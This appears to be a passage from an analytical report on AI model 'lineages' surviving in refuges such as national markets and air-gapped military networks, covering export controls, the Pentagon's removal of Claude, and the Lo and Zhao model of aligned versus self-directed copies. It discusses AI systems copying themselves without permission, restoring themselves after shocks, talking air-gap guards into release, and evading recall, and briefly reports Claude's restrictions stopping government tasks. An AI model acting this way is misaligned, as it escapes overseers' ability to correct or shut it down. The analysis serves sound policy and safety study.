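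Other local conditions may last longer. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that national differences will force models to diverge. They score each model on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, including those on language and where data is stored. A model's fitness is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights that vary by environment. For example, a regulated bank in the European Union might give trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley startup might give capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30. They claim that if the weights differ enough, the best models must differ too.

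A hypothetical comparison shows what this does and doesn't establish. All the scores are assumptions, and so are the two weights that Baciak and colleagues leave open for each buyer.

| | Foreign model | Local model | Foreign model hosted locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Trust | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Affordability | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Compliance | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fitness for the startup (weights 0.45, 0.15, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.765 |
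| Fitness for the bank (weights 0.20, 0.35, 0.15, 0.30) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

At first the startup prefers the foreign model and the bank prefers the local one, so both lineages have a market. But once the foreign developer opens a data centre in Europe and meets the local rules, its model is slightly better for the bank as well. Baciak and colleagues' argument implies that different countries will want different versions, but these need not come from different lineages, because one developer can adapt a single model for many countries. They also haven't calibrated their framework with data, so we can't use it to estimate how different national conditions would have to be to support separate lineages.

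Links to local services are harder for a foreign developer to reproduce. Users of Alibaba's payment app can order a milk tea by asking Qwen, which has their location and can take payment with one tap, according to Michigan Public (2026). Doubao is part of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Tencent's Yuanbao is part of the messaging app WeChat. A foreign chatbot might write better essays but lack the links needed to place such an order. If China opened its border to foreign chatbots, Chinese lineages would probably keep many everyday tasks, while foreign ones would have a better chance in work that needs no local connections, such as programming.

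This advantage depends on who owns the apps. Alibaba and Tencent develop their own models, so they have good reason to keep a stronger rival out of their apps. An owner without its own model would have less reason to do so.

### Bans and export controls

A government can abruptly remove a leading AI model from foreign markets. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

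Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and it trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

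Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, but it may not remain an isolated case. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

An export control of this kind helps weaker lineages abroad by removing a strong competitor, whereas an import ban helps weaker lineages at home. In this case, American users lost access too. The help was small because the interruption lasted only 19 days. If customers reconsider their supplier once a year, about 5 percent would have done so in that time. Anthropic's other models also remained available everywhere, so the Claude lineage never left these markets.

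In the longer term, the controls may reduce trust in hosted access. Companies that rely on it now know that a foreign government can cut them off the same day. Downloaded weights don't carry this risk, because no order can recall every copy. Some foreign buyers might accept a less capable open-weight model to secure their supply. This would give weaker lineages a new local advantage, which could outlast the controls. Repeated suspensions would also raise the loss rate of the strongest lineages, which favours weaker competitors in most of the ecological models.

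China proposed its own AI export controls in October 2026. Such controls limit how far Chinese lineages spread abroad, but they don't keep foreign lineages out of China. If both countries restricted exports of their best models, developers in third countries would benefit most, provided they could get enough chips.

Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek because of alleged security risks, according to Republic World. These measures restrict hosted access much more effectively than they restrict open weights. Digital Watch's *China gains ground in global AI race* reports that American companies including Pinterest and Airbnb use Chinese models in their products.

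A Chinese open-weight model can therefore enter the United States as a file, but a closed American model can enter China only through hosted access, which either government can block. On this evidence, China is a more secure refuge for its own lineages than the United States would be for weaker American ones. This difference depends on whether developers release their weights, and ByteDance keeps most of its models closed (Fortune, 2026).

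### How separate the stacks are

A national compute stack is the chips, software, data centres and models that provide AI in a country. In Sahneh and Scoglio's model, rival lineages can coexist if they spread through different hubs, so whether American and Chinese lineages coexist could depend on which parts of their stacks the two countries share.

JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most advanced hardware and models, and China as betting on rapid adoption, cheaper open models and exports of whole technology stacks. Chinese companies are building cloud infrastructure abroad and releasing models in local languages, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). Phones and telecom partnerships are therefore more central to China's expansion, while American developers rely more on large cloud providers. Anthropic, for instance, planned to restore Fable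 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own services.

Two lineages that share a hub compete for space there only if the hub can't serve both at once. In the two-network model, a node that has one virus can't get the other. A phone is similar, since it usually has only one default assistant. A model repository can serve both lineages, because adding one model doesn't remove another. On Hugging Face, an American platform, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama compete for developers but not for space. Qwen has overtaken Llama in total downloads there, according to *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*.

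| Hub | Do American and Chinese lineages share it? | Can it serve both at once? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Yes | Yes | Spreads both, and lets Chinese lineages into American markets |
| Cloud data centres | Partly, since American clouds can run Chinese open weights | Yes, if they have spare chips | Some competition for capacity |
| Default assistants on phones and in messaging apps | Mostly not | Usually not | Separate hubs make coexistence easier |
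| Advanced chips | Partly | Not the same chip at the same moment | Competition for supply, and dependence on whoever controls it |

The entries for likely effects are inferences, and the model fits chips least well. Lineages consume chips rather than spread from them, so a shared chip supply is closer to the single limiting resource in Hardin's principle. The country that controls the supply can also weaken its rival's lineages everywhere, including inside the rival's own borders.

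China is largely self-sufficient in models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that both countries have several organizations near the limit of what AI can do. The most popular chatbots in China run on Chinese models. Chinese models also influence models abroad. Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly on Qwen, according to Fortune.

A few other countries have lineages of their own. The services that Misra and colleagues track include GigaChat and Alice from Russia, CLOVA X from South Korea and Mistral from France. The list shows that these services have users, but not how many. A service with a national brand may also still run on foreign chips.

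National stacks are least independent in chips. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still described competitive Chinese AI chips at scale as something China might achieve eventually. China's chip industry may have advanced considerably since then, but the installation guide for Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, recommends chips from Nvidia or AMD, both American companies. Many users outside China therefore depend on American hardware to run a Chinese model, though the guide doesn't establish which chips the developer uses in China. The American stack also depends on foreign manufacturing, since Nvidia and AMD have most of their advanced chips made in Taiwan.

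A country that loses access to foreign chips can keep running AI on the chips it has already installed. Suppose each chip lasts five years and the country has bought the same number every year. If imports stop, it loses a fifth of its original capacity each year and has none left after five, unless domestic factories replace the chips that fail. More efficient models would let the remaining chips serve more people. A refuge that runs on imported chips can therefore survive a short embargo, but not one that continues after its chips wear out.

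## Air-gapped networks as refuges

An air gap is a stricter barrier than most national borders because it blocks downloads of open weights as well as hosted access. An air-gapped network should therefore be a safer refuge than a country, though a much smaller one.

### What counts as an air gap

According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020), two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them "only manually, under human control". An air gap therefore allows some movement, but a person has to carry out each transfer.

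Other uses of the term are looser. TechTarget distinguishes three kinds of air gap: physical isolation in a separate environment, separation from the network of other systems in the same room or rack, and "logical" air gaps, in which encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. A logical air gap fails CISA's first condition because the systems are still physically connected, and a wrong setting could open that connection.

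A private cloud may or may not be air-gapped. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Google offers both air-gapped and connected versions of Gemini for customers' own buildings. The US military's "impact levels" don't describe how a network is wired. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Breaking Defense (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a semi-official term. A classified network may link many bases and data centres, so a model that gets onto it could spread to many sites.

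In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that supposedly isolated tests of its models had been connected to the internet by mistake. Because a network's label or wiring plan can be wrong, operators have to check whether traffic from inside can reach the outside, and check again whenever someone changes the equipment.

### How models get in

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains how Anthropic's Claude models reached US military systems. Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test its security, give it prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with people's answers and other baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or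 shut it down.

Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the new model goes through the tests again.

A lineage enters these networks only if its developer supplies it, the testers pass it and the Pentagon approves it. The first entry is the hardest because the company itself must be vetted, which it doesn't have to repeat for each new version. Anthropic's vetting for clearance to support top-secret projects took 18 months. This favours established suppliers, much as an Allee threshold favours established populations.

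### Current deployments

Google Cloud says Gemini runs on Nvidia DGX B200 and HGX B200 systems, which Dell sells. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced in May that the company's Distributed Cloud and a separate air-gapped appliance had been authorized for secret data. Kobuke, also of Google, describes the US Air Force's use of a rugged, transportable version for small teams with poor connections. Companies can buy similar systems, and Cirrascale's *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* advertises Gemini in connected or fully air-gapped form.

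On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. There may be fewer than eight lineages, since some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud services. Breaking Defense reports that some of the companies were still finalizing the details. Officials did not say which models would run first, or when, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

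There appear to be no public figures on how often operators replace models on these networks. One case suggests that they can do so quickly, although the district court's account of it doesn't establish whether the systems were air-gapped. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, and the court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the time of a White House meeting on 17 April.

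These products have also weakened an older refuge. Google Cloud notes that organisations required to keep their data on their own premises could once use only open-source models. The reasoning is sound, although Google has a commercial interest in the comparison. An air gap sheltered open-weight lineages as long as the developers of closed models offered only hosted access. That shelter disappears when a developer agrees to install its model on the customer's side of the gap, even though the network is as isolated as before.

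### The ecology of an isolated patch

The central-supply model shows how much isolation could help a weaker lineage. It assumes many closed networks, each running one model and losing it once every five years on average. Two suppliers bring in their lineages equally often. The stronger lineage displaces the weaker on arrival, and the weaker can enter only empty networks. The table gives the long-run results as percentages of all networks.

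| How often each lineage arrives | Stronger | Weaker | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Once a year | 83 | 8 | 9 |
| Once in 7 years | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| Once in 50 years | 9 | 8 | 83 |

The weaker lineage does best at intermediate isolation, where it occupies only 17 percent of the networks. The stronger lineage takes over if models arrive more often, while most networks stay empty if they arrive less often, because nothing replaces a lost model.

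Isolation helps more if the weaker lineage is already installed. If it starts on every network and the stronger lineage reaches each network once a year, the weaker one loses half of its networks in seven months. If nothing ever arrives, losing half takes three and a half years. Isolation slows these losses, but the weaker lineage never regains a network it has lost.

A real operator can keep a spare copy of the weights, so a lineage can survive a broken server. It is lost mainly when the operator decides to stop using the model, or when chips fail and nobody replaces them. A satisfied operator might therefore keep one model for much longer than five years, but a single order could also remove it from every network at once.

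The installed model also falls behind models outside. Suppose approval takes three months and the operator replaces the model once a year. The model is then three months old when it enters service and 15 months old when it leaves. If open models take five months to match a closed one, an equally good open model exists outside two months after the installed model enters service. Approving that rival would take another three months, so it could be ready five months into the incumbent's service, seven months before the planned replacement. The incumbent would then stay only because the operator doesn't reconsider sooner, and the operator has more reason to reconsider as the gap widens.

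### Surviving lineage or stored copy

An old version on a closed network is a stored copy rather than a surviving lineage unless people still use it. Even a version in use may run for years without producing a successor if its developer goes out of business or stops supplying the network.

Whether a lineage continues inside an air-gapped network depends on what the operator can do with the weights. An agency with an open-weight model, spare chips and skilled staff can continue the lineage by fine-tuning new versions inside the network. An agency that runs a closed model under contract may have neither the right nor the means to do this. It then depends on the developer for successors, much as a sink population depends on immigrants, although a deployed model without successors stays unchanged and becomes outdated rather than dwindling.

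### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude off its networks for reasons other than performance. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the district court, it is undisputed that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February, three days before he announced the ban.

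Anthropic's contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. The court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give the main dates of the dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
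| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | The district court in California temporarily blocks the measures before it |
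| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | The district court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

One dispute was whether a developer can influence a model on a network it can't reach. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no access to deployed models, and the district court found this undisputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court's majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority pointed instead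 to later versions, which Anthropic shapes through training.

An air gap cuts the developer off from the installed copy of a model, but the developer still builds the copy that will replace it. The Pentagon can test each replacement before approving it, and the district court noted that the government had not explained in its record why such tests would be insufficient. The tests may still miss rare failures in any company's model.

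The courts also disagreed about the reason for the ban. The district court found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. It noted that the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote "we are very close here" about a contract. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its views on regulation. It added that restrictions built into Claude had stopped tasks for government users more than once. The district court found no sign of malice in one such incident, which involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the commercial version of Claude.

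The two rulings rest on different laws. The one before the district court concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person". The appeals court's majority held that the second law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law targets deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

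The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In ecological terms, Claude's removal looks more like local loss than displacement, since no better model drove it out. But competition may still have played a part. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and without them he might have kept Claude. At the same meeting he raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply it. The order also covered all of the Pentagon's systems, so the separation between networks did not protect the lineage from losing them all at once. Within two months, eight other companies had agreements for classified networks.

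Even if Anthropic won in court, it would still need the Pentagon's consent to bring Claude back, and its rivals would already be there. The district court's temporary order in March left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and the court's August ruling confirmed this.

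## Whether survival in a refuge limits a dominant lineage

An AI lineage can last indefinitely in a refuge without affecting anything outside it. The survival of rivals therefore doesn't guarantee the restraint on a dominant lineage that people who fear such dominance often hope for.

### Persistence, independence and power

A lineage persists if copies of it keep running and people keep using them. It is independent if it could continue without anything the dominant lineage's owner controls, such as weights, chips or updates. It has power over the dominant lineage if it can change what that lineage or its owner does. A closed model on an air-gapped network may persist for years, but it isn't independent if its developer trains every successor.

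Independence doesn't give a lineage power either. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips. Lineage A runs on 9 million of them, and lineage B runs on 200,000, or 2 percent, in a country that admits no foreign AI. The country trains its own models and makes its own chips. Each chip lasts five years, so the country needs 40,000 new chips a year to replace the old ones. If it makes these and also expands its stock as fast as the rest of the world, B keeps its 2 percent indefinitely.

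Now suppose A's owner begins to abuse its position. B has few ways to respond:

- **Taking customers.** If a tenth of B's chips are idle, they can take over about 0.2 percent of A's work.
- **Attacking.** If B uses all its chips to attack A's systems, and defence takes as much computing as attack, A can hold B off with 2.2 percent of its own chips.
- **Checking A's work.** If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the computing that producing it did, B could check 22 percent of everything A does. But A's owner would first have to let B see the work.

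B could therefore be a useful auditor, but only with permission. B's country might have other kinds of power. For example, if it owned the only factory for a part that A's chips need, it could threaten to stop deliveries, but it would have that power even if B didn't exist.

### From refuges to a balance of power

The argument that refuges would restrain a dominant lineage has four premises:

1. The barrier holds against the strongest lineage.
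2. The refuge is large enough to matter.
3. The lineage inside it would oppose the dominant one.
4. A world with several lineages is safer than a world with one.

### Can the barrier hold?

Legal barriers last only as long as governments want them, and barriers that rely on computer security weaken as attackers improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026), so even specialists can overestimate how long a barrier will hold.

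AISI also compares AI systems with human experts on cybersecurity tasks of different lengths to estimate how quickly attackers are improving. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate was 8 months. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections.

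Suppose it would take an expert 1,000 hours to break into a refuge, and the best AI can reliably complete tasks of 10 hours. That task length would have to double 6.6 times before AI could break in, which would take 31 months at the faster rate and 53 months at the slower one. Making the refuge ten times as hard to enter would delay this by only another 16 months at the faster rate. To keep the same margin at that rate, its defenders would have to make it almost six times as hard to enter every year. Hours of expert work are a crude measure of security, and the trend may not continue, but a barrier of this kind needs constant improvement.

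Real networks can have staff who watch for intruders, which AISI's simulations lacked. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, but this helps a refuge less than it helps most organizations, because the refuge's defenders have only the weaker lineage. They could use the stronger one for protection, but the refuge would then depend on the lineage it was meant to keep out.

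An air gap keeps out remote attackers but still depends on the people who carry data across. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues that people would struggle to stay in charge of a superintelligent machine. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether they could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. The same reasoning applies to the people guarding an air gap if a much more capable lineage can talk to them.

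### Defensible terrain

Buterin also argues, more hopefully, that places that are easy to defend tend to have freer and more plural government. He attributes Switzerland's survival as a decentralized democracy partly to its mountains. His other main example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described peoples who lived outside the control of lowland states. Buterin contrasts both places with the open Eurasian steppe. His *d/acc* (2025) adds that where defence is hard, the likely result is a period of general conflict followed by "rule by the strongest". He therefore wants developers to prioritize technologies that help defenders, such as secure software.

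The historical evidence is suggestive but selective. North Korea is mountainous and has one of the world's most centralized governments, while Denmark is flat and democratic. Terrain may help a free society survive, but it doesn't create one. Its protection can also fade. Scott's account of Zomia largely ends with the Second World War, after which roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills. Buterin himself writes that transport weakened the protection of distance in the twentieth century, and he fears that AI surveillance will leave opponents of a regime nowhere distant to regroup.

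The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, too soon for the world to finish building better defences.

Even if the argument is right, it does more to show that a lineage in a refuge can survive and stay independent than that it has power. In the earlier example, A has 45 times as many chips as B. If an attacker needs more than 45 times as much computing as a defender, B can hold out even if A attacks with all its chips. But if A's systems are equally easy to defend, A can repel an attack by all of B's chips with fewer than 4,500 of its own 9 million. The conditions that protect a refuge also protect the dominant lineage. Similarly, Switzerland stayed independent during the Second World War but didn't stop Germany from conquering France.

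### Size and ability

A small lineage might matter out of proportion to its share of chips if it is nearly as capable as the dominant one. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. The gap has since narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

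If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long. A model ten months behind can handle tasks less than a quarter as long, and one 15 months behind, like the oldest model in the earlier air-gap example, about a ninth as long. A refuge that keeps importing new open weights therefore stays much closer to the leader than one that closes itself off, but it relies on outside developers to keep publishing them.

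Several refuges might also combine. Ten refuges with 2 percent of the world's chips each would together have 20 percent. But to act as one, they would have to exchange models and plans, which means opening the barriers between them. Similarly, in Crawley and Tanaka's model of cooperating agents, groups that can't share discoveries lose the advantage of numbers.

### Would it oppose the dominant lineage?

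Surviving in a refuge does not by itself give a lineage a reason to resist the dominant one. One on a hospital's closed network, for example, just reads scans. A national lineage may have been trained on the dominant one's outputs and share many of its faults. Its owner might also prefer a profitable partnership to competing, as small states often side with a powerful neighbour.

A local lineage doesn't need motives of its own if a government directs it, and a government that excludes a foreign lineage presumably already distrusts that lineage. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the balance one between governments rather than lineages, and governments may have other priorities. One might shelter a local lineage mainly to monitor its own citizens, and do nothing to restrain a foreign company.

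If AI systems eventually made such decisions themselves, they might also gain more by cooperating with each other than by competing. Having many lineages would then do little to protect people.

### Is a plural world safer?

Buterin uses the term "polytheistic AI" for the proposal that many companies and people should develop AI, so that no system becomes far more powerful than the rest. Its supporters don't trust any single organization to control superintelligence, and this distrust seems to be common. In each of nine online polls that Buterin ran, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting one group monopolize it. But his respondents aren't representative of the public, and preferring delay to monopoly doesn't mean they favor having many competing AIs.

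Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, calling it an "inherently unstable equilibrium". Many markets tend towards monopoly, and an AI that could improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could respond. He also cites Ethereum, which deliberately avoids relying on any single program to run its network. The leading program's share fell from above 70 percent to below 45 percent, but only because people coordinated to reduce it. This is evidence that people can maintain plurality, but only through deliberate effort. Even a stable balance would not satisfy Buterin, because people might still live as the pets of superintelligent machines.

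Other critics focus on who would manage a plural system. *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarizes Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralization works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors, set boundaries and intervene when something goes wrong. *The Next Ecology* predicts that a population of self-replicating AI systems would be dangerous partly because they could develop abilities that no laboratory had seen, and researchers would then lose an important early warning.

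These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different groups of lineages. A refuge could contain several lineages whose owners can inspect them and turn them off, and these might restrain each other as rival companies do. It could also contain thousands of lineages that copy themselves without permission, and owners would have no such control over them.

### Shared failures

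Lo and Zhao examine when competition between AI lineages favours those that help people. In their model, each generation is a cycle of training and deployment, with a probability *p* of a shock that hits all copies at once, such as a flaw in shared weights or a loss of power. An "aligned" copy gives up a fraction *c* of its growth in normal times to provide a service to people, while a "self-directed" copy uses everything to multiply.

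After a shock, people restore aligned copies with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*. Lineages may also be able to restore themselves. Let *h* be this capacity relative to what people can provide. If people offer no other rewards and *s* is above one half, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one whose share of aligned behaviour is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

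or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Aligned behaviour works like an insurance premium, because it costs a little in normal times and brings help after a shock.

With a shock probability of 2 percent and a cost of 10 percent, the share is 20 percent if people always restore the right copies and lineages can't restore themselves. If people choose correctly only 90 percent of the time, it falls to about 8 percent. It falls to zero if lineages can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

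If people restore both kinds of copy equally often, competition never favours aligned behaviour. Only the lineage that helps people gives something up to do so, but every lineage benefits from a larger or more capable human population. Having many competitors is therefore not enough to make AI helpful. Lo and Zhao find that even when competition favours some aligned behaviour, there may be too little of it for people to survive.

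The model can't directly show whether separate refuges would protect a lineage against shared failures, because its shocks reach every copy of every lineage. As an extension, suppose a lineage runs at one site that fails in 2 percent of generations, and nobody restores it. It lasts 50 generations on average. With two sites that fail independently, and a survivor that always reseeds the other, both fail in the same generation once every 2,500 generations on average. But if half of each site's failures come from a flaw in their shared weights, the average time until both fail together drops to about 99 generations.

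Keeping copies of one lineage in several refuges thus protects it much better against fires and power cuts than against its own flaws. Protection against a flaw in the weights requires different lineages, and a small refuge that holds one could be very useful. Lineage B has 2 percent of the world's chips, too few to restrain lineage A, but it could help replace A. If a flaw forced everyone to stop using A, its 9 million chips would still work, and engineers could copy B onto many of them, provided B's country released the weights and the software suited the chips.

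The effect of a refuge also depends on who controls the backup. A refuge adds to people's influence if they hold the spare copies and decide which lineages to restore. But if a lineage can restart itself from a refuge, *h* rises and the lineage has less to gain from helping people. Lo and Zhao don't model refuges, so this is an inference from their formula.

### The recall problem

A refuge can preserve a dangerous lineage as easily as a useful one. Suppose researchers discover that a widely used model tries to copy itself without permission, and every major government wants it removed. Its provider can cut off hosted access but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Decoder notes that monitoring and limits on users depend on controlling access, so they don't reliably carry over to open models. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software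 but complied when the request was repeated.

AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A recall is also easiest during this gap, because a few companies can remove a dangerous ability from use while only closed models have it. Once open models catch up, a recall has to reach every operator.

An incomplete recall may achieve little. If it removes 99 percent of a lineage's copies and the rest double every month, the lineage recovers in less than seven months. Such a recall might also leave the wrong survivors, since in the competition–colonization model, randomly destroying patches eliminates the best competitor first and spares faster colonizers.

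*The Next Ecology* argues that an agreement between the United States and China would be much easier than one that included every country with substantial data centres. If each country independently has a 95 percent chance of complying fully, the chance that all comply is 90 percent with two countries but only 8 percent with fifty.

One way to reduce this problem is to control the chips. *d/acc* suggests developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. Industrial AI hardware would contain a component that allows it to keep running only if three international bodies sign an approval each week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't approve some and stop others.

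Such a system could reach some refuges that foreign law cannot, but Lineage B's country makes its own chips and could leave the component out. Since B has only 2 percent of the world's computing power, a pause could meet the 90 percent target without affecting B. If B's chips did contain the component, the pause would stop a safe alternative along with the dangerous lineage.

Governments could instead require each refuge to keep a list of the copies it hosts and a tested way to shut them down. This would make a recall easier without stopping every lineage at once. But the dominant lineage's owner could then press a government to use the shutdown procedure against a rival.
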